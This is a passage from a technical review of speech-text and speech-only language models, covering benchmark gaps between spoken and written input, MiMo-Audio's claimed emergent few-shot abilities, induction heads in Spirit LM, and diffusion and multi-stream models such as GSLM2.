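| Speech only | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| Speech, starting from text weights | 74.3 | 58.9 | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| Speech and text, starting from text weights | 72.6 | 58.8 | 83.0 | 60.8 |

As text is added, story scores rise slightly, while vocabulary and grammar scores fall slightly. The story tests contain roughly 2,000 stories, so a one-point difference could easily be chance, but scores on both tests rise at both steps. *Spirit LM* found larger gains in story understanding and no real change in vocabulary or grammar. These results suggest that text mainly helps a speech model follow what a passage is about.

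It is odd that grammar doesn't improve, because text models are good at it. Spirit LM scores 73.3 on the grammar pairs in text and 58.3 in speech, so it has learned the grammar but can't apply it well to speech units. One possible reason is that many pairs differ by a single small sound, such as the "s" in "eats", which is easily lost among the other units. A wrong story ending usually contains several words that don't fit, so the model can miss some of them and still choose correctly.

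The fall in vocabulary scores may not reflect a smaller vocabulary in Moshi. Défossez and colleagues also saw sWuggy scores fall after fine-tuning, but found that the words Moshi produced were no less varied or clear. They concluded that these tests are an unreliable guide to building a dialogue model, and turned to spoken questions instead. Text had a much larger effect on those results. The speech-only Moshi scored within about two points of the full version on Topic StoryCloze, while removing only Inner Monologue cut the full version's score on Llama Questions from 62.3 to 21.0.

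### The cost of hearing a question instead of reading it

Speech-text models still do worse when the input is spoken. Cuervo and colleagues define the text-speech understanding gap as the difference between the original text model's score on written input and the adapted model's score on the same input as speech. Moshi's gap is 5.7 points on Web Questions, 12.7 on Llama Questions and 33.6 on TriviaQA.

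The TriviaQA gap is due partly to how the questions are worded, not only to sound. Défossez and colleagues found that Moshi had trouble with questions that span several sentences or have an unusual structure, such as "a keloid is a type of what?" They attribute this to its fine-tuning on casual conversation, which rarely includes such questions. A later version of Moshi, according to its model page, *moshika rag candle bf16*, gets facts by sending the conversation as text to a separate retrieval system, and it keeps talking while it waits for the answer.

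In Maimon and colleagues' story tests, the story and its endings can each be written or spoken, so researchers can locate the loss more precisely. These scores are for the versions with several voices.

| Story and endings | SIMS, harder test | SIMS, easier test | Spirit LM, harder test | Spirit LM, easier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both written, original text model | 75.1 | 97.9 | – | – |
| Both written | 72.5 | 95.7 | 72.7 | 97.3 |
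| Spoken story, written endings | 67.7 | 93.3 | 68.5 | 94.7 |
| Written story, spoken endings | 60.7 | 75.3 | 62.6 | 79.8 |
| Both spoken | 60.3 | 88.3 | 62.8 | 90.0 |

On the harder test, speech training lowered SIMS's score on written stories by 2.6 points. The score fell another 4.8 points when the story was spoken, and 7.4 more when the endings were spoken instead of written. So the model can follow a spoken story fairly well but has more trouble estimating how likely a spoken continuation is. On the easier test, it did much worse with a written story and spoken endings than when both were spoken, which shows that switching from text to speech is itself difficult.

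A cascade avoids most of these losses. In *Spirit LM*, Whisper followed by Llama 2 scored 75.7 on the harder story test, while the Spirit LM model scored 61.0. This comparison favours the cascade because the recordings were clean and easy to transcribe, but it shows that the recordings contained enough information to choose the right ending far more often than Spirit LM did.

### What causes the gap, and a partial remedy

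Cuervo and colleagues divide the gap into two causes. Forgetting means that speech training has changed how the model handles text. Misalignment means that the model makes different predictions for the same words depending on whether it reads or hears them. They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

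forgetting = D(original model reading ‖ adapted model reading)

misalignment = D(adapted model reading ‖ adapted model hearing)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after the text "The capital of France is" and 0.5 after the same words in audio, with the rest going to a single wrong answer. The misalignment is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The researchers add up these values over many passages.

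Researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter text model to take in speech and answer in text, and tested them on six sets of questions about general knowledge, reasoning and everyday situations. Misalignment alone explained about 75% of the variation in the models' scores on spoken questions. Forgetting alone explained 46%, but it explained only about 5% of the remaining variation after accounting for misalignment. This is a correlation among related models, but it is consistent with the story tests, in which speech training did little harm to reading.

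More training made the problem worse with the standard method, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a transcript. The researchers' natural recordings were audiobooks and conversations, so the model became better at continuing those and less consistent on other subjects.

The remedy they tested is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The original text model reads a passage while the adapted model hears parts of it, and the adapted model learns to match the original's probabilities for every possible next word. A transcript supplies only the word that came next, whereas these probabilities also show what the original model thinks of the alternatives. The adapted model can therefore keep more of its general behaviour even when the recordings cover few subjects. The training penalty combines both methods:

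L = α × (difference from the original model) + (1 − α) × (penalty on the actual next word)

With any distillation, misalignment fell as training continued. The researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.32 with α at 0.25 and at 0.13 with pure distillation. When they replaced the natural recordings with synthetic speech made from a broad collection of educational web pages, the estimated level dropped to 0.04. Distillation therefore helps greatly but doesn't fully make up for the narrow range of subjects in recorded speech.

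Synthesising a whole text collection is expensive, so Cuervo and colleagues' final method, SALAD, combines distillation on natural speech with a smaller amount of synthetic speech, chosen to cover subjects that the recordings lack. They applied it to models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On spoken versions of the six sets of questions, these did better than most speech-adapted models of similar size and about as well as the strongest, with less than a tenth of the training speech. However, SALAD was tested only on answers in text. It therefore addresses the drop in performance when questions are spoken, but not the further drop that SIMS showed when the continuation was spoken too.

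## 2025–2026: Few-shot learning and the claim of emergent abilities

The speech-text models of 2024 could answer questions aloud, but developers still had to fine-tune them separately for tasks such as translating speech or changing a speaker's voice. In 2025, the electronics company Xiaomi reported that its model could do several such tasks when given 16 examples in the prompt. The subtitle of *MiMo-Audio*, "Audio Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", echoes the title of the GPT-3 paper. Xiaomi calls the result a "GPT-3 moment" for speech and reports that these abilities appeared suddenly during training.

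MiMo-Audio was also trained on a large amount of text, so these abilities may not have come from the audio. Researchers also disagree about whether such sudden jumps in ability are real.

### From 200 tokens a second to 6.25

Xiaomi's developers thought earlier speech models had failed to generalise for two reasons. Many used tokens that discard voice and tone, and a model can't learn to change a voice that is missing from its input. The earlier models had also been trained on too little audio.

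MiMo-Audio's tokenizer is a codec with 1.2 billion parameters. It encodes sound 25 times a second using eight codebooks, which gives 200 tokens a second. The first two codebooks have 1,024 entries each (10 bits per token) and the other six have 128 each (7 bits), so a second of sound takes 25 × (2 × 10 + 6 × 7) = 1,550 bits. The tokens preserve the voice fairly well, but the developers exaggerate when they call this "lossless", since an uncompressed 16-bit recording at the same sampling rate takes about 250 times as many bits.

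Text also shaped the tokenizer. While training it on 11 million hours of audio, the developers attached a language model that had to write transcripts and descriptions of each recording from the tokens alone. The training penalty was:

L = 10 × (penalty on the written text) + (error in the rebuilt sound) + (error from rounding to codebook entries)

The first term favours tokens from which the words are easy to recover. This helps link speech with text, but it makes MiMo-Audio's tokens, unlike GSLM's units, depend partly on transcripts.

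To shorten the sequence, a small transformer called the patch encoder packs four frames, or 32 tokens, into one vector. The main network processes 6.25 positions per second of audio. This makes long prompts practical, because all the examples have to fit into a window of 8,192 positions. Sixteen pairs of five-second recordings last 160 seconds and take up 1,000 positions, instead of the 32,000 they would take up if every token had its own position.

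Another small transformer, the patch decoder, turns each output of the main network back into 32 tokens. Predicting all eight codebooks of a frame at once often gives poor sound, because each codebook corrects the error left by the previous ones. The decoder therefore runs each codebook one step behind the one before it. It first predicts codebook one for frame one, then codebook one for frame two together with codebook two for frame one. A patch of four frames takes 4 + 7 = 11 steps.

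### Two stages of training

Xiaomi started with its own 7-billion-parameter text model, MiMo-7B-Base. The first training stage used 2.6 trillion tokens, counting each patch as one token. The data was ordinary text, transcribed speech, audio with written descriptions, and passages that switch between speech and text. This stage penalized errors only in the text predictions, so the model learned to understand speech but not to produce it.

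In the second stage, the developers added speech continuation and speech synthesis and trained the patch decoder for the first time. This stage used 5 trillion tokens, of which 2.4 trillion were audio. At 6.25 tokens per second, the audio comes to about 107 million hours, roughly ten times as much as any earlier open speech model had used.

Text still dominated the training loss, with a weight of 100 for each text token and a combined weight of 36 for the eight codebooks. When the model produced speech in training, it alternated between five text tokens and five audio patches until the text ran out. The words could therefore guide the sound, as in Moshi.

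### Answering and imitating from examples

The developers built SpeechMMLU, a test of general knowledge, by having a speech synthesiser read 8,549 multiple-choice questions from MMLU in various voices. They presented the same questions in four ways, with the question and the answer each either written or spoken. Every prompt contained five examples. The table compares MiMo-Audio with three other speech-text models on this test, where guessing would give about 25%.

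| Question and answer | Baichuan-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Step-Audio2-mini | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both written | 71.1 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Spoken question, written answer | 29.9 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Written question, spoken answer | 16.7 | 0.0 | 63.4 | 71.5 |
| Both spoken | 31.9 | 11.8 | 51.8 | 69.1 |

MiMo-Audio lost only 3.4 points when both the question and the answer were spoken, while Step-Audio2-mini lost 22.3.

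Kimi-Audio answered 67.9% of the spoken questions correctly in writing, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its score of zero for spoken answers. It probably failed to produce answers that the test could recognise, much as GSLM rarely answered with a valid label in the 2023 experiment by Hsu and colleagues.

MiMo-Audio's gap between written and spoken answers is small on some tests but larger on Big Bench Audio, a set of reasoning problems. After fine-tuning for conversation, the model scored 72.9% when it answered in writing and 60.2% when it answered aloud. GPT-4o-Audio's gap was smaller, with 70.2% in writing and 67.2% aloud.

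For tasks that turn one recording into another, the developers put 16 pairs of recordings in the prompt. In the speed test, for example, each pair had the same person saying the same sentence at two speeds, and the model had to convert a new sentence from the first speed to the second. Other pairs differed in voice, emotion or background noise, or matched English sentences with Chinese translations. The developers say the training data did not include voice conversion, style transfer or speech editing.

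However, they published scores only for voice conversion and translation. For the other tasks, they offer a page of sample recordings, which doesn't show how often the model failed. They acknowledge that the model learns less well from examples when the task involves background music or complex sound events.

### The jump at 0.7 trillion tokens

The developers repeatedly tested the model during training on four tasks that required spoken output. They report that performance was negligible until about 0.7 trillion tokens, then rose steeply and leveled off. The ranges below are the axis ranges in *MiMo-Audio*'s plots.

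| Task | Examples | Score | Range of the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question, spoken answer | 5 | Share of correct answers | 0 to 80% |
| Spoken question, spoken answer | 5 | Share of correct answers | 0 to 70% |
| Voice conversion | 16 | Similarity to the target voice | 5 to 40% |
| Speech translation | 16 | COMET, a learned measure of translation quality | 45 to 75 |

Only the question tasks clearly start near zero. The translation curve starts much higher, but COMET can give a bad translation a substantial score, so the model may have been unable to translate at first. Voice conversion improved greatly but ended at around 40%. Encoding and rebuilding an English recording gives a similarity of 85%, so if the two scores are comparable, the converted voices were only a rough match.

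The developers argue that the abilities appeared together because they depend on a shared competence in speech. This is plausible, but all four tasks also require the model to produce speech, which it began to learn only in the second stage. The plots almost certainly start with that stage, because they end at about 2 trillion tokens, fewer than the first stage used. At the start of the second stage the patch decoder was untrained, so the model would have failed any test of spoken output, regardless of what it had learned in the first stage.

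Part of the jump may therefore have come from the model's speech becoming intelligible. Plotting its scores when it answers spoken questions in writing would help to check this, because it had already been trained to understand speech for 2.6 trillion tokens. If those scores started high, the sudden change was mainly in the model's ability to speak, not in its knowledge or its ability to use examples.

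Some of these abilities were not new either. The text model Xiaomi started with could already answer written exam questions and probably translate between English and Chinese. To do these tasks aloud, MiMo-Audio had to connect those abilities to sound. Voice conversion is better evidence that it learned something new from the prompt, since the target voice appears only in the examples. Even there, it may have used a general ability to continue patterns, which it first learned from text.

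A comparable model trained without text would help separate these explanations, but the developers report no such experiment. They also didn't train a version with tokens that discard the voice, so they haven't shown that preserving the voice was necessary for the jump.

### How a score can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues more generally against claims of emergence, attributing many jumps in ability to the way researchers score answers. A model may improve steadily at predicting each token, while the share of completely correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

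Suppose the average penalty per token is ℓ. The typical probability of getting one token right is then e^(−ℓ). If an answer has n tokens, all of them have to be right, and errors are independent, then:

P(whole answer right) ≈ (e^(−ℓ))ⁿ = e^(−nℓ)

The following invented example uses a 20-token answer. The penalty halves with each row, as it might with each large increase in training.

| Penalty per token | Chance of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
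|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 11.0 | 0.00001% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.9 | 13.5% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.0 | 36.8% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 0.5 | 60.7% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row, but the last column alone shows almost nothing in the first three rows and then a rapid rise to 61%.

The same calculation makes a well-known result less dramatic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, cites three-digit addition accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for text models with 6 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, respectively. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. That is still a large improvement, but the smaller models would already have been getting some digits right.

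Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than chance would predict. Earlier tests had been too small to detect such low success rates.

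"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for text models. More than 92% of these cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores, which check whether the answer matches exactly or whether the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The paper also showed that strict enough scores could produce apparent jumps in image models.

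### Evidence that some jumps are real

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained text models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU, all three scored no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then their accuracy rose.

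Du and colleagues then measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which can rise even when their choices stay the same. This probability began to rise at the same threshold. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities also fell more noticeably below the threshold, but it had already been falling before then. They argue that this earlier fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models were getting better at the task. The threshold is specific to their text tokens and training data, so it can't be used to predict when a speech model will improve.

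Partial credit can also hide a failure. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, so an answer of 2,724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Berti and colleagues use this example to argue that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to measure arithmetic. They also cite French–English translation, where text models improved suddenly even when scored with BLEU, which gives partial credit.

Chance differences between training runs make a curve from a single run harder to interpret. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small transformers many times from different random starting weights. Near the size at which an ability first appeared, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between, even when performance was measured with a continuous score. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model of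 each size could see a sudden jump. MiMo-Audio's curves appear to come from a single run, so the improvement might occur at a different point in another run.

All-or-nothing scores can also be the ones that matter in practice. A person who needs a translation gains little from a model's improving predictions if every sentence it produces is still wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that researchers often identify the smooth measure only after the jump has happened. Developers might therefore not have known to look at a measure that could have predicted the change.

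*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models during single training runs.

For MiMo-Audio, the scoring argument best fits the question tasks, where each answer counts as right or wrong and even one second of speech requires 200 codec tokens. The simple formula exaggerates the effect, because listeners can understand speech in which many tokens are slightly off. Still, gradually clearer pronunciation could suddenly increase the number of recognisable answers. The other two scores also rose steeply even though they give partial credit, so strict scoring probably doesn't explain the whole result.

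A more direct test would measure the model's loss on the correct spoken reply, with and without examples in the prompt. If the benefit of the examples was growing before 0.7 trillion tokens, the model was already learning to use them, but the published scores did not show it.

### What one example teaches Spirit LM

Some researchers think that performance curves cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. Berti and colleagues favour the view of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that evidence of emergence should include an internal mechanism that explains the new ability. Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by disabling it and checking whether the ability disappears.

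*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, April 2026) tested in-context learning on a simple task with Spirit LM, a speech-text model built from Llama 2. Each prompt contained a written sentence and a recording of it, followed by a new written sentence that the model had to read aloud.

In the basic test, the example and the new sentence shared no words and were unrelated in meaning. For instance, the example might be "the boy judged the adult" and the new sentence "a secretary forgets a cousin". The researchers paired each of 100 new sentences with ten sets of examples, in active and passive versions, and used a speech recogniser to check what the model had said.

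One example clearly improved the results, and a second helped a little more, but further examples made almost no difference. The model often got small words or verb endings wrong while saying the main words correctly. It did better when the example shared words with the new sentence, but not when the two only had words with similar meanings, such as "uncle" for "cousin".

The example may only have shown Spirit LM which of its skills to use, rather than taught it to read aloud, because its training had already taught it which sounds go with which written words. GSLM's task in 2023 was more demanding because the labels were arbitrary and the model could learn their meaning only from the prompt.

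### Copying speed but not pitch

To find out what else the model picked up from the examples, the researchers changed the speed of the recordings. Doubling the speed made the model read the new sentence much less accurately, while halving it did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly. The model also partly copied the speed of the examples. It spoke more slowly after a single slow example, but clearly sped up only after about three fast ones.

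Flattening the pitch affected neither the accuracy nor the pitch range of the output. The researchers also lowered the volume of some examples from about 67 to 30 decibels. The output's loudness did not change with one synthetic voice and increased slightly on average with the other, so the model was not copying the volume.

These differences probably have more to do with the speech units than with in-context learning. The version of Spirit LM in this study uses only HuBERT units, which lose most pitch information. Flattening the pitch therefore changes the input very little, whereas changing the speed changes the number of units. Spirit LM Expressive, which also has pitch and style tokens, would better test whether speech models can copy intonation from examples.

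### Induction heads

Pouw and colleagues then looked for induction heads, which earlier researchers had found in text models. Attention heads in a transformer let each position draw information from earlier positions. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue a sequence it has seen before.

Suppose the units 12 40 93 occur early in a prompt and the model later reaches another 12. A typical induction head then works in three steps:

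1. An attention head in an earlier layer has already added information to each position about the token before it. The position of unit 40 therefore contains the information that 12 came just before.
2. At the second 12, the induction head searches for an earlier position that followed a 12. It finds 40.
3. It copies information about 40 to the current position, which makes the model more likely to predict 40 next.

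If the model produces 40, the same process predicts 93 next. The head's operation doesn't depend on what the units mean, so it can also work on unfamiliar sequences. In text models, in-context learning improves sharply at about the time these heads form during training, so they may cause at least one kind of sudden improvement.

To find such heads in Spirit LM, the researchers calculated how strongly each one attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token:

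score = average attention from position i to position j + 1, where the token at i also occurred earlier at j

They calculated this separately for text tokens and speech units over 120 prompts and selected the 50 heads with the highest scores for each. Spirit LM has the same 1,024 heads as Llama 2, so each group contains about 5% of them. The two groups shared 25 heads, leaving 25 selected only for speech and 25 only for text.

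The researchers then switched off different groups of heads by setting their outputs to zero, and retested the model on 4,000 prompts per condition.

| Heads switched off | Number | Effect on reading the new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on speech | 50 | Large drop |
| Highest scores on text | 50 | Large drop |
| High scores on speech only | 25 | Similarly large drop |
| High scores on text only | 25 | Smaller drop |
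| Random heads | 50 | Small drop |
| Heads that attend most to unrelated earlier tokens | 50 | Slight improvement |

Pouw and colleagues write in their abstract that removing the top induction heads completely removes the model's in-context learning. The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the induction heads matter, and removing just 25 heads, about 2% of the total, had a strikingly large effect. However, the task also requires the model to produce intelligible speech. Heads that track repeated speech units may be necessary for speaking in general, in which case removing them would lower the score even if the model could still learn from the example. Testing whether the altered model could continue ordinary recordings would help separate these effects.

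Induction heads could also explain why slow examples are more useful than fast ones. Slow speech contains more repeated units, which give the heads more chances to find a match. The heads attended more to matching speech units when the examples were slow, but the researchers have not yet tested whether this causes the difference in accuracy.

Spirit LM's induction heads probably didn't arise from training on speech alone. Llama 2 already has induction heads, and it generally scored higher than Spirit LM on sequences of text tokens. Training on speech may therefore have weakened this behaviour, which might help explain why text models tend to learn better from examples. Pouw and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. In principle, a speech-only transformer could also develop induction heads, because recordings contain repeated sequences too.

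### The test missing from speech-only models

Most research on few-shot learning from speech has used models that also learned from text. *TICL* (2025), for example, describes a way to help multimodal models recognise difficult speech. A separate speech recogniser first makes a rough transcript of the new recording. The system then finds recordings with similar transcripts and puts them in the prompt with their correct text. Earlier researchers had used randomly chosen examples, which improved recognition of accented English by a relative 19.7%.

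*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) tested SALMONN, which combines a speech encoder with a text model. The prompts gave the instructions, category definitions and examples as text, and only the recording to be classified was speech. Such a test shows whether a text model can apply written examples to speech, but a speech-only model couldn't take it.

No one appears to have repeated the 2023 test, in which a model had to learn from labelled recordings, on a newer speech-only model. Higuchi and colleagues tested GSLM2 on paired comparisons and on continuing recordings. Their largest model has 6.5 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as GSLM and close to MiMo-Audio's size. If GSLM2 failed the 2023 test, small size would be a less plausible explanation than it was for GSLM's failure.

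## 2026: Speech-only models trained on millions of hours

MiMo-Audio and most other large speech models of 2025 got much of their ability from text. In 2026, researchers at Apple and Meta returned to training models on speech alone, using about a thousand times as much as GSLM had. Both groups thought speech units were limiting the models. Apple's group dropped the units and trained on the sound itself, while Meta's group looked for better units and used six sets of them at once.

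In April, Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple concluded that making speech-only models bigger was impractical without a new speech representation, a new kind of model or added text. In November, Higuchi and colleagues at Meta reported that a new representation had closed much of the gap with text models trained on the same material.

### Generating speech by removing noise

Ramapuram and colleagues used continuous diffusion, a method common in image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to a real recording and a network learns to remove it. To generate speech, the network starts with pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

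Their model receives ten seconds of speech and generates the next 30. At 80 vectors a second, that is 800 vectors of context and 2,400 of continuation, each with 80 numbers. Only the continuation gets noise:

noisy value = √a × clean value + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. The network predicts a mixture of the noise and the clean value, called the velocity:

v = √a × noise − √(1 − a) × clean value

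Suppose a is 0.64, the clean value is 1.0 and the noise is −0.5. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5, and v is 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.6 × 1.0 = −1.0. If the network predicts v correctly, the clean value can be calculated from v and the noisy value, as 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × (−1.0) = 1.0. The training penalty is the squared error in v, with a cap on how much the nearly clean examples count.

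When the noise is heavy, many continuations are possible and the network can only predict something like their average, so generation takes many small steps. The network works on all 30 seconds together, so the start of the continuation can depend on its end. This is impossible for a model that predicts one unit after another. A separate network then converts the finished vectors into a waveform.

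At each step the network runs twice, once with the real context and once with silence in its place. The program combines the results:

prediction = v(silence) + w × (v(context) − v(silence))

Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary prediction, which produced poor samples. The researchers therefore used values of 2 and 4, which exaggerate the influence of the context.

### A measure of "languageness"

Ramapuram and colleagues couldn't use the paired tests with a diffusion model, so they needed a score that depends only on samples. They ran a phoneme recogniser on generated and real speech, counted how often each sequence of one to five phonemes occurred, and compared the two sets of frequencies:

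pJSD = ½ D(generated ‖ average) + ½ D(real ‖ average)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and "average" is the midpoint between the two distributions. The score is zero when they match. If real speech contained only two sequences, equally common, and a model produced one of them 50% of the time, the other 25% and a sequence that never occurs in real speech 25%, the score would be about 0.11.

The researchers call what this measures "languageness", but the name overstates it. Five phonemes cover only a phrase as short as "the cat", so a model that strung common words together at random could do fairly well. The score also does not depend on whether the end of a sentence agrees with its beginning. The researchers would have preferred to transcribe the output and measure its perplexity, but they found speech recognisers too unreliable on speech at this level.

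### What improved with more compute

They trained models with 0.6 million to 11.5 billion parameters at ten compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. The data was 7 million hours of English conversation from public sources. The loss followed a slightly different formula from the one Cuervo and Marxer had fitted to speech units in 2024:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of vectors. The fit gave E = 0.0055, A = 0.0638, B = 29.8, α = 0.40, β = 0.56 and γ = 0.71. Without the extra exponent γ, the average error of the fit stayed above 5%.

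Other measures behaved in different ways:

| Measure | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|
| Loss | Follows a power law down to a floor |
| pJSD | Improves predictably as the loss falls |
| Predicted ratings of how enjoyable and understandable the content is | Improve predictably, but level off below real speech |
| Predicted ratings of sound quality | Soon reach the level of real recordings, then stop improving |

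Even a modest model sounds clean, and additional compute improves the content. When the researchers extrapolated the curves for the content ratings, the predicted ratings did not reach the range of real speech at any compute budget. The researchers acknowledge that this forecast depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The ratings also come from a neural network instead of listeners.

At the largest compute budget, the best model under the formula has about 825 million parameters and trains on roughly 700,000 hours of audio. Its predicted loss is 0.0061 and the floor is 0.0055, so further scaling could remove only about a tenth of the loss, though that tenth could easily include most of what makes speech meaningful.

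The paper suggests that developers with high budgets could choose a smaller, faster model with little loss of quality, but that model might be noticeably worse at language. The researchers found that at these budgets, a wide range of model sizes gives a loss within 0.001 of the best. The best model's loss is only about 0.0006 above the floor, so a model within that range could be more than twice as far above it.

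They also suggest that the 2024 forecast for speech units may have been too pessimistic, because Cuervo and Marxer kept the same training settings at every scale. The newer study adjusted the settings to each model's size. It still found the same general pattern of slow, predictable improvement, so diffusion didn't remove the basic difficulty.

### A 16-billion-parameter model that sounds natural

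Ramapuram and colleagues then trained a much larger model on tens of millions of hours of unfiltered conversation. Given five minutes of speech, it generates another minute. It produces the voices of several speakers in several languages, with convincing emotion and intonation, but what they say doesn't stay coherent for long.

Unlike the models in the scaling study, this one is not strictly speech-only. It receives extra information about the context from the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on recordings paired with transcripts. The researchers froze the encoder and used it only to extract features, but those features had already benefited from text. The model's lack of coherence is more striking because it had some indirect help from text.

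The larger model's loss was 0.0047, below the supposed floor of 0.0055, and its pJSD fell from 0.210 to 0.177 with strong guidance. The floor therefore came from the earlier design, not from speech itself. The researchers take this as a sign that richer representations help. They may be right, but they also changed the model's size, data and context length, so the result doesn't show how much Whisper's features contributed.

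The lack of coherence probably comes largely from the training penalty, which, as in earlier models, depends far more on whether the voice is convincing than on whether the content makes sense. Contradicting something said half a minute earlier may add almost nothing to the penalty. Sound quality levelled off early, which fits this explanation. A short memory is a less likely cause, because the model had five minutes of context. However, the paper gives no score for coherence, so its conclusion rests on the samples.

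### SpidR 2.0 learns its units during training

GSLM2 keeps the basic design of GSLM. Its encoder, SpidR 2.0, has 90 million parameters and was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks. SpidR 2.0 learns its vectors and the groups they belong to together, whereas with HuBERT, researchers trained the encoder first and grouped its vectors afterwards.

It does so with two copies of a 12-layer network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives a complete recording, while the student receives the same recording with about half the frames masked. At each layer from the fifth upwards, a small output network, or head, converts each 20-millisecond frame into probabilities for 256 possible codes. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the masked frames:

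L = − Σ P(code from teacher) × ln P(code from student), summed over the 256 codes and averaged over masked frames and layers

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which gives the student a fairly steady target. This penalty doesn't update the teacher directly.

There are two ways to cheat. If both networks gave every frame the same code, they would always agree and the codes would be useless. They would also agree if every frame got equal probabilities for all 256 codes. Higuchi and colleagues block both with an extra term:

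extra penalty = μ × (average uncertainty about each frame's code) − λ × (variety of codes across all frames)

The first part favours a confident choice for each frame, and the second favours using many codes overall.

The units are coarser than usual. At layer 7, the network uses 128 of the 256 codes, and a unit lasts 66 milliseconds on average, close to the 82 milliseconds of a phone in the same recordings. On the test of telling near-identical sounds apart, the encoder's vectors had an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 3.9% for the original SpidR and 4.5% for HuBERT. This was the lowest among about 40 encoders, including several trained with transcripts.

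Learning the codes during training had a separate benefit. A small language model scored 65.6 on sBLIMP with the learned codes, compared with 62.6 when the researchers instead applied k-means to the same layer's vectors, again with 128 groups.

### Why six streams help

Earlier systems took their units from one layer of the encoder, but different layers contain different information. In SpidR 2.0, layer 10 is best at distinguishing phonemes and layer 7 is best at recognising the same word in different recordings. Language models trained on units from shallower layers do better on vocabulary and grammar, while those trained on units from deeper layers do better on stories. A system that uses only one layer therefore loses some of these advantages.

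GSLM2 uses all the layers from 5 to 10, so six units describe each moment. To shorten the sequence, it drops a frame only if none of the six units has changed. With two streams, four frames might look like this:

- Layer 7: 12, 12, 12, 40
- Layer 10: 5, 5, 8, 8

The program removes the second frame, where nothing changes, and keeps the other three. With six streams, at least one usually changes from one frame to the next, so about 37 of the original 50 frames a second remain, and the sequence is roughly twice as long as with one stream. GSLM2 improved grammar despite these longer sequences, which suggests that what the units contain matters more than sequence length, which researchers had treated as a major obstacle since the 2024 work on syllables.

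Six streams might help simply because averaging six guesses reduces mistakes. Higuchi and colleagues tested this with models of 300 million parameters trained on 6,000 hours:

| Units | sWuggy | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stream, layer 7 | 73.9 | 65.1 | 74.7 |
| Six copies of layer 7 | 73.7 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| Six random draws from layer 7 | 69.9 | 61.0 | 68.4 |
| Layers 5 to 10 | 76.3 | 67.2 | 78.9 |
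| Layers 5 to 10, without self-distillation | 68.5 | 57.3 | 70.1 |

Copying one layer six times did not improve results, so the gain comes from the differences between layers. The last row shows that without a particular training method, six streams were clearly worse than one.

### Predicting the streams together

GSLM2 converts each of the six units into a vector and averages the vectors. A transformer processes the sequence of averages and produces a summary of everything so far, which the model then uses to produce two kinds of output.

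Six separate heads each predict the next unit in one stream. They can't generate speech well by themselves, because they make their choices independently. One might pick a unit typical of "s" while another picks one typical of "t". A small additional transformer, the generative head, therefore chooses the units one after another:

P(six units | past) = P(u₁ | past) × P(u₂ | past, u₁) × … × P(u₆ | past, u₁, …, u₅)

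GSLM2 takes the layers in the order 10, 5, 6, 9, 8, 7, starting with the stream that carries the least information. Moshi predicts the codec tokens for one moment in a similar way, but its tokens describe finer and finer details of the sound, while GSLM2's streams describe the content of speech at different levels.

The training method in the table's last row addresses repeated units. In a combined sequence, a unit often repeats because another stream has changed, and predicting the repeat teaches the model little. The researchers therefore also train GSLM2 on one stream at a time, with the repeats removed. They use its predictions on this easier task as targets for the combined sequence, at the positions where the unit changes. They call this self-distillation because the model learns from its own predictions.

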